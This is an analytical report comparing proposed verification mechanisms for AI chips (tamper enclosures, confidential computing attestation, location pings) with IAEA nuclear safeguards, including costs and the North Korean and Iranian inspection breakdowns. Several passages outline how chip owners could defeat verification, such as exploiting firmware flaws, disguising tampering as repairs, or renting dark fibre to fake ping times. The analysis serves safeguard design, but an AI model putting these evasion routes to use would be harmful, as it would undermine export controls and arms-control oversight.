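| Tamper-responsive | Sensors trigger the erasure of keys or permanently disable the chip | Needs a battery, and a false alarm may destroy a working chip |

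Tamper evidence deters an owner who wants to cheat in secret, but not one who is ready to break the agreement openly. Mechanisms that limit future use therefore need an enclosure that responds to tampering. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" message and that someone investigate any chip that stops sending it. The message would be the equivalent of a nuclear instrument's state-of-health signal.

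An enclosure also has to let heat out. A single AI chip can give off up to 1,200 W, so either air or liquid must pass through the protected boundary, or the barrier between the chip and its cooler must be very thin. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of four small cryptographic processors sold in enclosures with the highest US government security rating. They had found no published case of one being broken, although an older IBM model had been. They thought a state could probably defeat even the best of these products, but could not estimate the cost per device.

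A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around the chip, but someone will need to open it more often. If each chip has a 2% chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure with 72 chips has this chance of needing to be opened:

1 − 0.98⁷² = 77%

Each time the equipment is opened for repair, someone could disguise tampering as maintenance. Designers could include spare chips so that broken ones can stay inside, or inspectors could attend the repairs.

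Nuclear methods might be the quickest to introduce. Petrie and Aarne think seals and continuous video would be fairly simple to adapt, partly because data centres already have cameras. They estimate adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. They acknowledge reports that some Cold War seals were breakable, but doubt that anyone could tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

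### The security record of confidential computing

Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who don't want the cloud company's staff to see their data. The processor runs the customer's program in a protected area and signs a statement about it. Workload attestation would rely on the same functions, so past failures of confidential computing are relevant to it.

In a 2026 review, Ansari calls the history of SGX, Intel's version for individual programs, cautionary. Researchers repeatedly found new ways past the isolation of its protected area. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that researchers still sometimes discover serious flaws in such systems that attackers can use without physically tampering with the hardware. Ansari also cites a study of small embedded processors in which automated tools rediscovered flaws that people had already found by hand and patched. Finding such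 flaws may therefore be getting easier.

An owner who wants to falsify reports might keep the flawed firmware instead of installing a patch. The service that checks the chip's attestation can reject reports from outdated firmware, but that works only if an update can fix the flaw and nobody has already used the flaw to obtain the chip's key.

Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. According to Ansari, these systems are generally not designed to withstand such attacks. The RAND report says that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and it calls for more research into mechanisms that would remain secure in an adversary's possession.

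Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for the original market, because a cloud company that attacked its own machines could lose its customers if they found out. It doesn't suit arms control or export controls well, because a smuggler or an unwilling state has physical access to the chips and may have little reputation to lose.

### Access, numbers and time

The position of a chip in a foreign data centre differs from that of a nuclear instrument in several ways:

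| | Instrument in a nuclear plant | AI chip in a buyer's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Operator's staff, usually with seals or cameras to record interference | The owner, at any time |
| Number of units | Hundreds in a large plant at most, often of different kinds | Thousands or more of the same model |
| Time available to an attacker | Until the next visit or remote check | The working life of the chip |
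| Value of one success | Usually access to one container, room or signal | One chip, or every chip of the model if the flaw is in the shared design |
| Later visit | Provided for in the safeguards agreement | Only if a law, contract or treaty provides for it |

The owner of thousands of identical chips can also destroy some with little loss while looking for a weakness, whereas an operator who damages a nuclear seal has to explain it at the next inspection.

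However, physical attacks on chips are hard to repeat at scale. If a laboratory has ten workbenches and each can alter one chip a day, altering 10,000 chips would take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a new generation of chips makes the previous one useless for frontier development after 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the altered chips might have lost much of their value by the time the laboratory finished. A firmware flaw could be far more damaging because the owner might be able to exploit it across the whole cluster in a day.

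Ansari divides likely attackers into three groups. Companies avoiding a fee or a reporting rule would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing protections can largely address. Well-funded criminals or other private groups might physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits, but even they would struggle to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a state interfering with the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

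Inspectors can take advantage of how slowly physical attacks scale. If an owner has altered 1,000 chips out of 10,000, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance is 3%, but ten chips can't do much training. A small sample may be enough to deter large-scale tampering, if inspectors are allowed in and their examination reliably detects it. Ansari's comparison with IAEA seals depends on that access, because a tamper-evident chip that nobody inspects again offers little more assurance than an ordinary one.

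If a seal fails, inspectors can usually remeasure the plutonium, but they can't remeasure a finished training run if someone has corrupted its only log. Chips should therefore send signed summaries out of the data centre often, to a place where the owner could not later change them. The owner could then falsify only data the chip had not yet reported.

### Whether required mechanisms make chips less secure

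Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that any function added for verification also gives attackers a new way to compromise the chip. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the same chips would be sold in the United States and allied countries. Someone who found a flaw in the location mechanism might use it to locate or disrupt the chips in military or government systems. Older chips might keep the flaw as long as they remained in service.

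O'Grady cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. Officials repeatedly said the chip was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw in the function that gave the government access. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that location checks would reuse security functions already in the chips. Cloud customers already rely on remote attestation, and Nvidia already has authenticated channels for it. A software update could add the timed replies without new hardware, and the software could not slow the chip. The group also quotes a clause saying the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

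The answer is fairly convincing for location checks. The Clipper chip was designed to give outsiders access to private messages, whereas a timed reply carries little more than a signature. Sites without an internet connection could use audits or certification instead, which would keep some of the most sensitive chips out of the system. But reusing functions doesn't remove their existing flaws, and it gives attackers another reason to look for them. Records of chip locations would also need protection.

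O'Grady's warning applies more strongly to mechanisms that can disable a chip. A flaw in a location check might reveal or falsify a chip's position, while a flaw in a licensing system might stop a hospital's computers. The clause that the CAIS Action Fund quotes limits what the bill requires, but O'Grady notes that the Senate version also directed officials to study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. Rokkasho's separation of inspectors' data from plant controls suggests a safer design, in which the reporting function cannot stop the chip. This is harder to guarantee when the same firmware handles both reporting and control.

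The CAIS Action Fund also reassures buyers that the chip's owner would control the location software. That helps with certification, but the owner is the party the check is meant to hold to account. If the key is secure, the owner can't forge a reply from another chip. The owner can still switch the software off, which would leave the regulator with an unresponsive chip to investigate.

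## What built-in verification costs and who pays

A camera in a nuclear plant costs more than its purchase price. Someone has to plan a place for it, lay its cable, service it and look at the pictures, and the operator may have to interrupt work for the inspector who does so. Verification functions in chips have similar costs, but different people bear them:

| Cost | At a nuclear plant | For AI chips |
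|---|---|---|
| Design and equipment | The operator pays for space, power and cable routes, and the IAEA for its own instruments | The chip designer, and whoever runs the servers |
| Retrofit | Mostly the operator, if the plant itself has to change | The designer writes an update and the owner installs it |
| Inspectors' time | The IAEA and the state inspectorate, plus the operator's escorts | The regulator or auditor, plus the owner's staff |
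| Lost output | The operator | The chip's owner |
| Delay | The operator and its lenders | The designer and its customers |
| Exposure of secrets | The operator and the supplier of its technology | The designer, the owner and the owner's customers |

### Dividing the bill at a nuclear plant

Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the state and the agency each pay for their own duties. The agency reimburses the state or operator for extraordinary expenses caused by its specific requests, but only if it agreed to do so beforehand. It also pays for any additional measurements or samples its inspectors request. Member states fund the agency, so countries without nuclear plants help pay for inspections of other countries' plants.

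In practice, the costs are divided less clearly. Rokkasho's operator cut the sheaths out of the accountability tank at the IAEA's request, but under the rule it could pass on the cost only if the agency had agreed in advance. Japan also paid for much of the LASCAR forum, though the agreement did not require it to.

Safeguards' share of Rokkasho's cost depends on how shared instruments are counted, because the operator needs many of them anyway. The share looks large if it includes the full cost of a shared tank sensor, but is almost nothing if it includes only the equipment that copies the sensor's signal. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to who pays for what than to the total cost.

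Staff time is easier to value. Johnson expected Rokkasho's automated data collection to replace four or five inspectors, about the number needed to staff one post around the clock (168 hours a week ÷ 40 = 4.2). If an inspector costs $250,000 a year with travel and support, the saving would be $1 million to $1.25 million a year. The cost of maintaining and eventually replacing the measuring systems and cameras has to be subtracted from that. Nobody has been able to check Johnson's forecast, because the plant has never reached full operation.

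For a power reactor, lost output can easily outweigh the price of the equipment. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 MW × 24 hours × $50 = $1.2 million a day

If an inspector needs an extra eight-hour shift to reach an awkwardly placed seal, and the reactor can't restart until the inspector has finished, the operator loses $400,000 that a designer could have saved by moving a bracket.

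The loss of secrets is the hardest cost to value, but the expense of protecting them is visible. Brazil had to redesign its centrifuge casings, and operators of enrichment plants plan inspection routes and put up visual barriers. The party that wants to keep the secret pays most of this expense, which is one reason operators would rather keep inspectors out altogether.

### Does early design save money?

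Advocates of safeguards by design say that it pays for itself by avoiding retrofits. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design*, a 2010 Idaho National Laboratory report by Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, makes this claim and recommends life-cycle cost analysis for choosing between designs. This analysis combines the cost of building a feature with what it costs or saves in every later year of the plant's life. But the method works only if the plant's owner includes the IAEA's costs, and Bjornard and colleagues found that owners had no motivation to do so.

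An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a better layout for a spent fuel store adds $500,000 to the construction cost. Over the next 40 years it saves the IAEA $60,000 a year in inspectors' time and the operator $20,000 a year in escorts and interruptions. At an interest rate of 5%, a saving of one dollar a year for 40 years is worth about $17.16 today:

saving to the IAEA = $60,000 × 17.16 = $1.03 million

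saving to the operator = $20,000 × 17.16 = $0.34 million

The layout would cost $500,000 and save the operator and the IAEA a combined $1.37 million, so it is worth building. But an operator that pays the full cost and counts only its own savings would lose about $157,000, so it will turn the layout down. If the IAEA contributed $200,000, both would gain, but the agency would have to find that money years before it saw any savings. A state could instead require the layout, which would leave the operator with the loss.

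There is little evidence that safeguards by design has saved time or money. About 100 people from 13 countries met in Washington in December 2010 to discuss it. *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards* (Lockwood, Peranteau et al., 2011) lists advocating the practice among the meeting's fundamental objectives, but also records broad agreement among participants that governments, industry and the IAEA still needed to find strong business cases, with specific examples of savings. Participants did have examples of early planning, such as a Canadian reactor design, the ACR-1000, and discussions between Sweden, Finland and the IAEA about underground stores for spent fuel. But nobody has built an ACR-1000, so there is no operating record from which to measure what the planning saved.

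The retrofits at Tokai and Rokkasho show that late changes are expensive. Rokkasho's late data system, for example, forced the operator to change how it formatted its declarations. These cases are anecdotes, because nobody built the same plant with better planning to compare costs. They also leave out the cost of early planning, such as the years of committee work on J-MOX.

Bjornard and colleagues proposed trying their safeguards-by-design process on a planned US gas-cooled reactor, but only until the end of preliminary design. The trial could have shown the cost of early coordination but not the savings, which are supposed to come during construction and operation.

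Early design is most likely to save money on things that are cheap to include during construction and expensive to add later. Suppose a spare cable duct costs $20,000 while the walls are going up and $200,000 afterwards. Ignoring interest, it is worth including if there is more than a 10% chance that someone will need it. The case for installing a particular camera or computer early is much weaker, because it would cost about the same later and the one bought early may turn out to be the wrong model. Bjornard and colleagues note that the inspection scheme for a large plant often keeps changing until shortly before start-up, so their list of what designers should know by the end of preliminary design is limited to space, power, data transmission, and openings for cables.

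Designers can't plan for requirements they don't know about. Lockwood and colleagues report that the IAEA's inspection approaches for particular plants are confidential, and that in 2010 companies had little guidance on what would apply to them. The IAEA's later guides for designers reduced this problem.

### Under $1 million, or "non-trivial"

For chips, the cheapest published estimate is for location checks by timed reply. In 2024, IAPS put the cost at less than $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years. The figures behind this are for the landmark servers. IAPS thought that several dozen at most would cover the world, because most of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe is far from any restricted country and needs only a few. Parts of Asia and eastern Europe would need about one for each large city. IAPS called its prices "extremely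 tentative". For 48 servers they come to:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up one server | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Running one server for a year | $2,000 | $6,500 |
| Setting up 48 servers | $72,000 | $144,000 |
| Running 48 servers for a year | $96,000 | $312,000 |
| Total after five years | $552,000 | $1.7 million |

The total stays under $1 million for more than nine years at the low prices but passes $1 million in the third year at the high prices, so the estimate is reasonable for the servers alone. IAPS warns that placing landmarks close to every important site, which would make cheating harder, would raise the cost significantly. But even 500 servers would cost only $1 million to $3.25 million a year to run.

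Staff cost more than servers. If the system needed ten staff at $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year, over six times the high estimate for running 48 servers. Someone also has to write and maintain the chip's software, give each chip a secret key, keep the register up to date and investigate the chips that don't reply.

CSET was assessing this larger task in 2026 when it judged that location verification was possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Besides servers, the system it recommends needs inspectors to follow up leads and a central record of the chips. The two findings are compatible because IAPS priced the servers, while CSET assessed a working enforcement system. A budget of $1 million would pay for the pings but not for the staff to act on them.

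Either amount is small compared with the trade it would pay to police. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, US prosecutors accused smuggling rings of trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. The servers would cost less than 1% of that.

### When pings become cheaper than visits

In the CSET simulations that Feldgoise described to Tavenner, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Nobody has yet run either system on a large scale to test this result.

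A simpler calculation shows where the advantage comes from. Assume that a central ping system costs $3 million a year, including staff and the register, and that each site visit costs $20,000. The alternative is to visit every site once a year without any pings. With pings, inspectors visit only the sites with late or missing replies:

| Sites | Visit every site once a year | Pings, with visits to 10% of sites | Pings, with visits to 50% of sites |
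|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 million | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| 200 | $4 million | $3.4 million | $5 million |
| 500 | $10 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| 2,000 | $40 million | $7 million | $23 million |

If one site in ten needs a visit, pings become cheaper than visiting every site at about 167 sites. If half do, the figure rises to 300. The higher rate is a real possibility. After experimenting with real ping times, IAPS concluded that more than half of correctly declared chips might fail a check based on the speed of light in a vacuum, the safest limit. Using the slower speed of light in fibre would reduce false alarms but make it easier for smugglers to cheat.

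Visits look better in this table than in CSET's simulations because the table compares only costs. One visit a year detects less than frequent pings do. Monthly visits would cost $240,000 per site, and pings would then be cheaper for 13 or more sites. The number of chips at each site matters less, because a random sample of 60 is almost as informative at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000.

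Cheaper kinds of inspection don't change the comparison much. IAPS reviewed near-term methods and says that video inspections take fewer resources than visits but are easier to fake, including with AI-generated video. It also says that timed replies reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so inspectors would have to make some visits there.

Verification also imposes uneven costs on smugglers. For example, an operator could rent dark fibre to speed up replies. IAPS roughly estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, or about $94,000 to $1.4 million a year. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would add less than 0.5% a year to the $300 million cost of 10,000 chips. For a smuggler with ten chips, the line could cost more than the chips. The expense would therefore discourage small smugglers far more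 than a state-backed data centre, which may already have access to such a line.

### What functions inside the chip would cost

Location checks are cheap because they reuse parts the chip already has. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update.

Mechanisms that meter or limit computing would take up some of the chip's capacity. O'Gara and colleagues still listed cost, effects on operation and lead time among the open questions in 2025. But the technical estimates by Petrie and Aarne and by Ansari give an idea of the scale. The table applies them to a data centre with 100,000 chips, at the same assumed $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total:

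| Mechanism | Technical estimate | Equivalent cost at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting all traffic on the fast links | 3% of computing power | 3,000 chips, or $90 million |
| 10,000 off-switches in each chip | 0.5% of transistors | $15 million, if price rises with the number of transistors |
| Sealed enclosures of 72 chips, with 2% of chips failing each year | All 72 chips stop for a day (assumed) at each repair | About 400 chips idle all year, or $12 million |

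These figures are rough, and better designs could reduce them. Even so, losing 3% of the computing power at one large site would cost far more than a worldwide network of landmark servers.

The performance lost to a verification function costs more than designing it. If a chipmaker spent $100 million on development and sold a million chips, the design would add $100 to the cost of each. A 3% loss of performance on a $30,000 chip would cost $900. A function that is expensive to design but takes little capacity may therefore be the better choice for chips, whereas a nuclear plant has to recover its design costs from one site.

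Enclosures also take up inspectors' time. At the failure rate in the table, the site would need about 2,000 repairs a year, or five or six a day. If inspectors had to attend each one to rule out tampering, they would need to be at the site permanently, as they were at the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant. Tamper-responsive enclosures can also destroy good chips by mistake. If they destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, the owner would have to replace 100 chips, at a cost of $3 million.

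The chip's owner would bear most of these losses, while the regulator or the other parties to a treaty would gain the assurance. Idaho's researchers found the same mismatch in nuclear plants. A chipmaker has little reason to use transistors to save a government the cost of inspections, and IAPS expects that manufacturers would rather not add hardware to crowded chips. An exporting state could make the function a condition of sale, but the chipmaker would then also risk losing foreign customers.

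The division of costs for location checks is still open. IAPS thought a government agency could afford the servers. CSET would at first let each responsible company choose its own method, which would leave industry to pay for development and testing. In the version TRT World describes, Nvidia runs the servers, and customers install the software and keep it running.

### Decades for a plant, a few years for a chip

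A nuclear plant's designers set the positions of its walls, pipes and cable ducts once, and the operator then works with that layout for decades. According to Lockwood and colleagues, the state must send the IAEA design information no later than 180 days before construction begins. Many decisions that affect inspection may already be fixed by then, so advocates of safeguards by design want discussions to start earlier.

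Chip designers have a new chance to build in verification with each generation. They can also change firmware after the sale, but only within the limits of the hardware. Nvidia planned its location feature for Blackwell chips first because they have more security and attestation functions than the older Hopper and Ampere chips, which it was still exploring how to support. Nvidia could introduce the feature quickly only because engineers had already built those functions into Blackwell for confidential computing.

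If a new hardware function misses one generation, the chips sold in the meantime will lack it for as long as they remain in use. How much this matters depends on how fast sales are growing. Assume that chips last five years and that every new chip has the function from a certain date:

| Time since the function was introduced | Share of chips with it, if sales are steady | Share, if sales double every year |
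|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 52% |
| 2 years | 40% | 77% |
| 3 years | 60% | 90% |

Because the number of AI chips in use is growing rapidly, starting verification late would do less damage than it would in nuclear plants, where an omission can last for the life of the building. But rapid growth also means that about half of all chips in use would be less than a year old, so delaying verification by a year would let a very large number of chips leave the factory without it.

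Some costs also recur because chip design cycles are short. Once inspectors have verified the pipes in a reprocessing cell and the operator has closed the cell, the verification should remain valid for years. With chips, outside experts would have to examine each new generation from each manufacturer, and every firmware update that affected the verification functions. A small verification processor that stayed the same across generations would reduce this work, but designers would have to keep using an older part in their newest products.

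## States that accepted, limited or ended built-in nuclear verification

Inspections require a state to spend money and time and give up some secrecy, but nearly every state with nuclear plants accepts them. North Korea and Iran accepted inspections but later withdrew much of their cooperation. What happened to the seals, cameras and monitors there shows how much built-in verification depends on the host state's cooperation.

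### Why states let inspectors in

States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must legally accept safeguards, but joining is voluntary, and some states accepted inspectors before the treaty existed. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), Japan concluded the world's first safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1959. It wanted Canadian uranium for a research reactor and had to accept inspections to get it. Japan had no duty under the NPT to accept them until it joined in 1976. It now has nuclear cooperation agreements with more than a dozen states and with Euratom, and would risk losing the supplies they provide if it broke its safeguards commitments.

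Inspection can also reassure neighbours. Mexico asked the IAEA to inspect all its nuclear activities in support of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Mexico's agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1968, before the NPT did, according to Carlson and colleagues. Japan separates plutonium, which could worry its neighbours, so it publishes the size of its stocks every year and has a policy of keeping only plutonium that has a specified use.

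Japan has put money and staff into nuclear inspections. Its Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out much of the national inspection work, had about 160 staff and a budget of 3.1 billion yen (about $26 million) in 2018. In 1999 Japan became the first country with power reactors to accept the Additional Protocol. In 2004 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity in the country. The IAEA then began to coordinate its measures across Japanese sites, which allows fewer routine inspections.

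The Euratom states set up their own inspectorate. Their 1957 treaty gave its inspectors access to civilian nuclear material in every member state, including France and later Britain, so a West German company faced the same inspectors as its French competitors. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries ratified the NPT only in 1975, after negotiating an agreement that let the IAEA use Euratom's inspections. That arrangement has lasted about half a century, despite disputes such as the one over the centrifuges at Almelo.

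### What the nuclear-weapon states offered

During the NPT negotiations, some states complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states. In 1967 US President Lyndon Johnson replied that Americans were "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He promised to let the IAEA inspect all US nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. The promise covered more than 80 reactors.

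All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary offer agreements. On paper, the American and British agreements come close to Johnson's promise, while the other three cover less, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013). Each state may withdraw a plant from its offer at any time.

The IAEA has inspected few of the plants that the five nuclear-weapon states have offered for inspection, because inspections cost money and add little in a state that already has nuclear weapons. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering all nuclear material at about 875 locations in those five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. That was more than four times what the IAEA then needed for its existing inspections. Carlson and colleagues add that when the agency's budget is tight, it usually cuts inspections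 under the voluntary offers first.

Where inspections took place, somebody had usually asked or paid for them. In 2013 the IAEA was inspecting one of two enrichment plants that Russia had supplied to China, because Russia's contract required it. The agency was also inspecting plutonium in France and Britain, because some reprocessing customers had insisted on it.

The offers therefore did much more to resolve the complaint about principle than the complaint about cost. Japanese operators still had far more inspectors in their plants than American operators did, and in 2013 some governments were still asking for wider inspection of the nuclear-weapon states on grounds of fairness. Johnson's promise may have helped governments persuade their industries to accept the NPT, but its effect is hard to separate from their other reasons for joining.

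### North Korea cuts the seals

When a host state withdraws its consent, three things matter: whether the equipment keeps working, whether removing it gives a warning, and whether anyone acts on that warning. The answers are clearest for North Korea.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003). By December 1993 it let inspectors do little more than maintain their seals and cameras, and the IAEA said this gave no meaningful assurance. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plants at Nyongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Two inspectors lived at the site and 15 cameras ran around the clock. The most sensitive item was a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, with enough plutonium in them for several bombs.

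In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and oil deliveries stopped. Press releases from the IAEA (2002) and a later IAEA chronology record what followed:

- 12 December: North Korea announces that it will restart its plants and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras.
- 21–22 December: it cuts most of the seals at the reactor, then removes those in the spent fuel pond.
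- 23–24 December: it cuts seals and disables cameras at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants.
- 27 December: it declares that the inspectors' mission is over.
- 31 December: the last two inspectors leave.

North Korea disabled the monitoring equipment as soon as it chose to. According to the IAEA, officials covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while about a hundred people watched. The inspectors saved the tapes.

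The warning was clear, and the seals and cameras had made it more precise. Because they had covered the pond until that weekend, other governments knew how many rods were at stake and when North Korea could have started to extract the plutonium. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), Joe Biden, then a US senator, estimated that reprocessing the rods would let North Korea build four to five more weapons within months.

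Governments responded too slowly to stop North Korea from using its plutonium for weapons. The IAEA estimates that plutonium in spent fuel can be converted into weapon components in one to three months. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board noted "with grave concern" that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material (IAEA (2003) resolution text). Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The Board sent the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a weapon.

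### Iran narrows its consent, 2007 to 2022

Iran reduced inspectors' access in steps, starting with a reporting rule rather than equipment. In March 2007, after new Security Council sanctions, Iran stopped applying the rule that states must declare a plant once they decide to build it, and went back to the older six-month deadline. The IAEA objected that Iran could not make this change on its own.

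In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant already well under construction beneath a mountain at Fordow. Days later, the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had known about it. Iran's dropping of the rule had been a warning that it might build something it did not want to declare, but did not show where to look. The UN imposed more sanctions in 2010.

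Iran resumed applying the rule under the 2015 nuclear agreement, in exchange for sanctions relief. It also applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Routine inspections do not cover these workshops because they hold no nuclear material. The protocol and the extra monitoring cost the agency an estimated €10.4 million a year, with €4.6 million of that to come from voluntary contributions (IAEA, 2025).

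The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures, including the early-declaration rule. The IAEA's cameras in the workshops kept recording for more than a year afterwards, but Iran held the recordings and offered to release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022, during a dispute with the Board over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras.

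The monitoring equipment in Iran kept working for a while without the government's full consent, but it gave inspectors no assurance because nobody outside Iran could see its recordings. The removal of the equipment was public and a clear warning that inspectors were losing track of centrifuge production. The IAEA Board had just passed a resolution criticizing Iran, but it did not take the matter to the Security Council, and talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement failed. In 2023, Iran allowed some equipment to be reinstalled.

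North Korea and Iran both ended monitoring after they stopped receiving the benefits they had accepted it for. Each accused the United States of breaking the agreement, and the United States accused each of cheating. Whoever was right, a state that accepts extra monitoring in exchange for a benefit is unlikely to allow that monitoring for long once the benefit ends.

### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

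On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Israel's attack must have taken far longer than a day to plan, so the timing does not show that the Board's finding caused it.

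The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. In this case, war interrupted the inspections before the host did. But on 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. The table combines what the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) report about access with later news reports and a joint statement by Australia, Canada and New Zealand:

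| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 June 2025 | Declared nuclear plants, but not centrifuge workshops |
| 13 June to late August 2025 | Nothing |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Bushehr power station and some other undamaged plants, with many refusals; none of the bombed plants |
| 28 February to the end of May 2026 | Nothing, after the United States and Israel attacked again |
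| June to November 2026 | Bushehr only, in early June and in September |

In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran tried to restore access by agreeing in Cairo on procedures for inspections at all declared plants. UN sanctions returned on 28 September at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran suspended the agreement, although its president said the country would stay in the NPT (Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution.

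The most serious loss is knowledge of the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. In significant quantities, it amounts to:

440.9 kg × 60% ÷ 25 kg = 10.6

The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not seen this stock for 17 months. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported early in 2026 that the agency and Western governments believed most of the stock had survived the bombing.

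Without access, the IAEA has had to rely on commercial satellite images. By February 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but inspectors could not tell what the vehicles carried. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November it said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

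Iran and Western governments dispute who is to blame for inspectors' lack of access. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November its ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason kept inspectors out and that the inspectors had long been ready to return, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

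Both arguments have some force. Of Iran's 22 declared plants, 13 escaped damage in June 2025, including three units at Bushehr. The IAEA said in its June 2026 report that it had received no access to the other ten undamaged plants, and bomb damage cannot explain that. But the war that began in February was still going on in September, when US forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A government under attack has an obvious reason not to report where its remaining uranium is, and the United States, one of the four states demanding that Iran do so, had bombed the sites itself.

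Bushehr may be the exception because Iran depends on a foreign supplier there, as Japan did when it first let inspectors in. Russia built the plant and supplies its fuel, so Iran has more to lose by closing it to the IAEA.

The Board was required to report its finding to the Security Council, but put this off in June and September 2025 and again in March 2026 to give Iran time, according to the UK government (2026). It reported Iran in September 2026, with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). China and Russia voted against. FDD, a US think tank that favours pressure on Iran, did not expect them to support new penalties in the Council (*IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

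### What inspectors lose when the record breaks

Once continuity of knowledge breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again. They can do that only if it is still there and the host presents it.

If Iran presented all 440.9 kg of its uranium enriched to 60%, inspectors could weigh and measure it and account for it again. If 42 kg were missing, containing about one significant quantity, and Iran said it lay under a collapsed tunnel, inspectors would have to dig for it or accept Iran's word. Cameras installed that day would show only what happened afterwards.

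A gap in the production record is even harder to fill. Suppose a workshop makes 100 centrifuges a month and the inspectors' cameras are off for a year. The workshop makes 1,200 centrifuges in that time, but the host country declares 900 and hides the rest. Even if the cameras then record every new centrifuge correctly, the inspectors' total stays 300 too low. The inspectors can check the declaration against purchases of materials and the workshop's records, but the host country keeps many of those records and can alter them.

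In Iran the two gaps make each other worse. Even if inspectors found all the uranium they had verified, they could not rule out that Iran had enriched more at an undeclared plant, because they have not known since February 2021 how many centrifuges it has. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors. These could restore access to the plants but could not recover the missing years of monitoring.

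Inspectors returned to North Korea's Nyongbyon nuclear site in July 2007 and put back seals and cameras, which confirmed that the reactor was shut. The seals and cameras did not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated since 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

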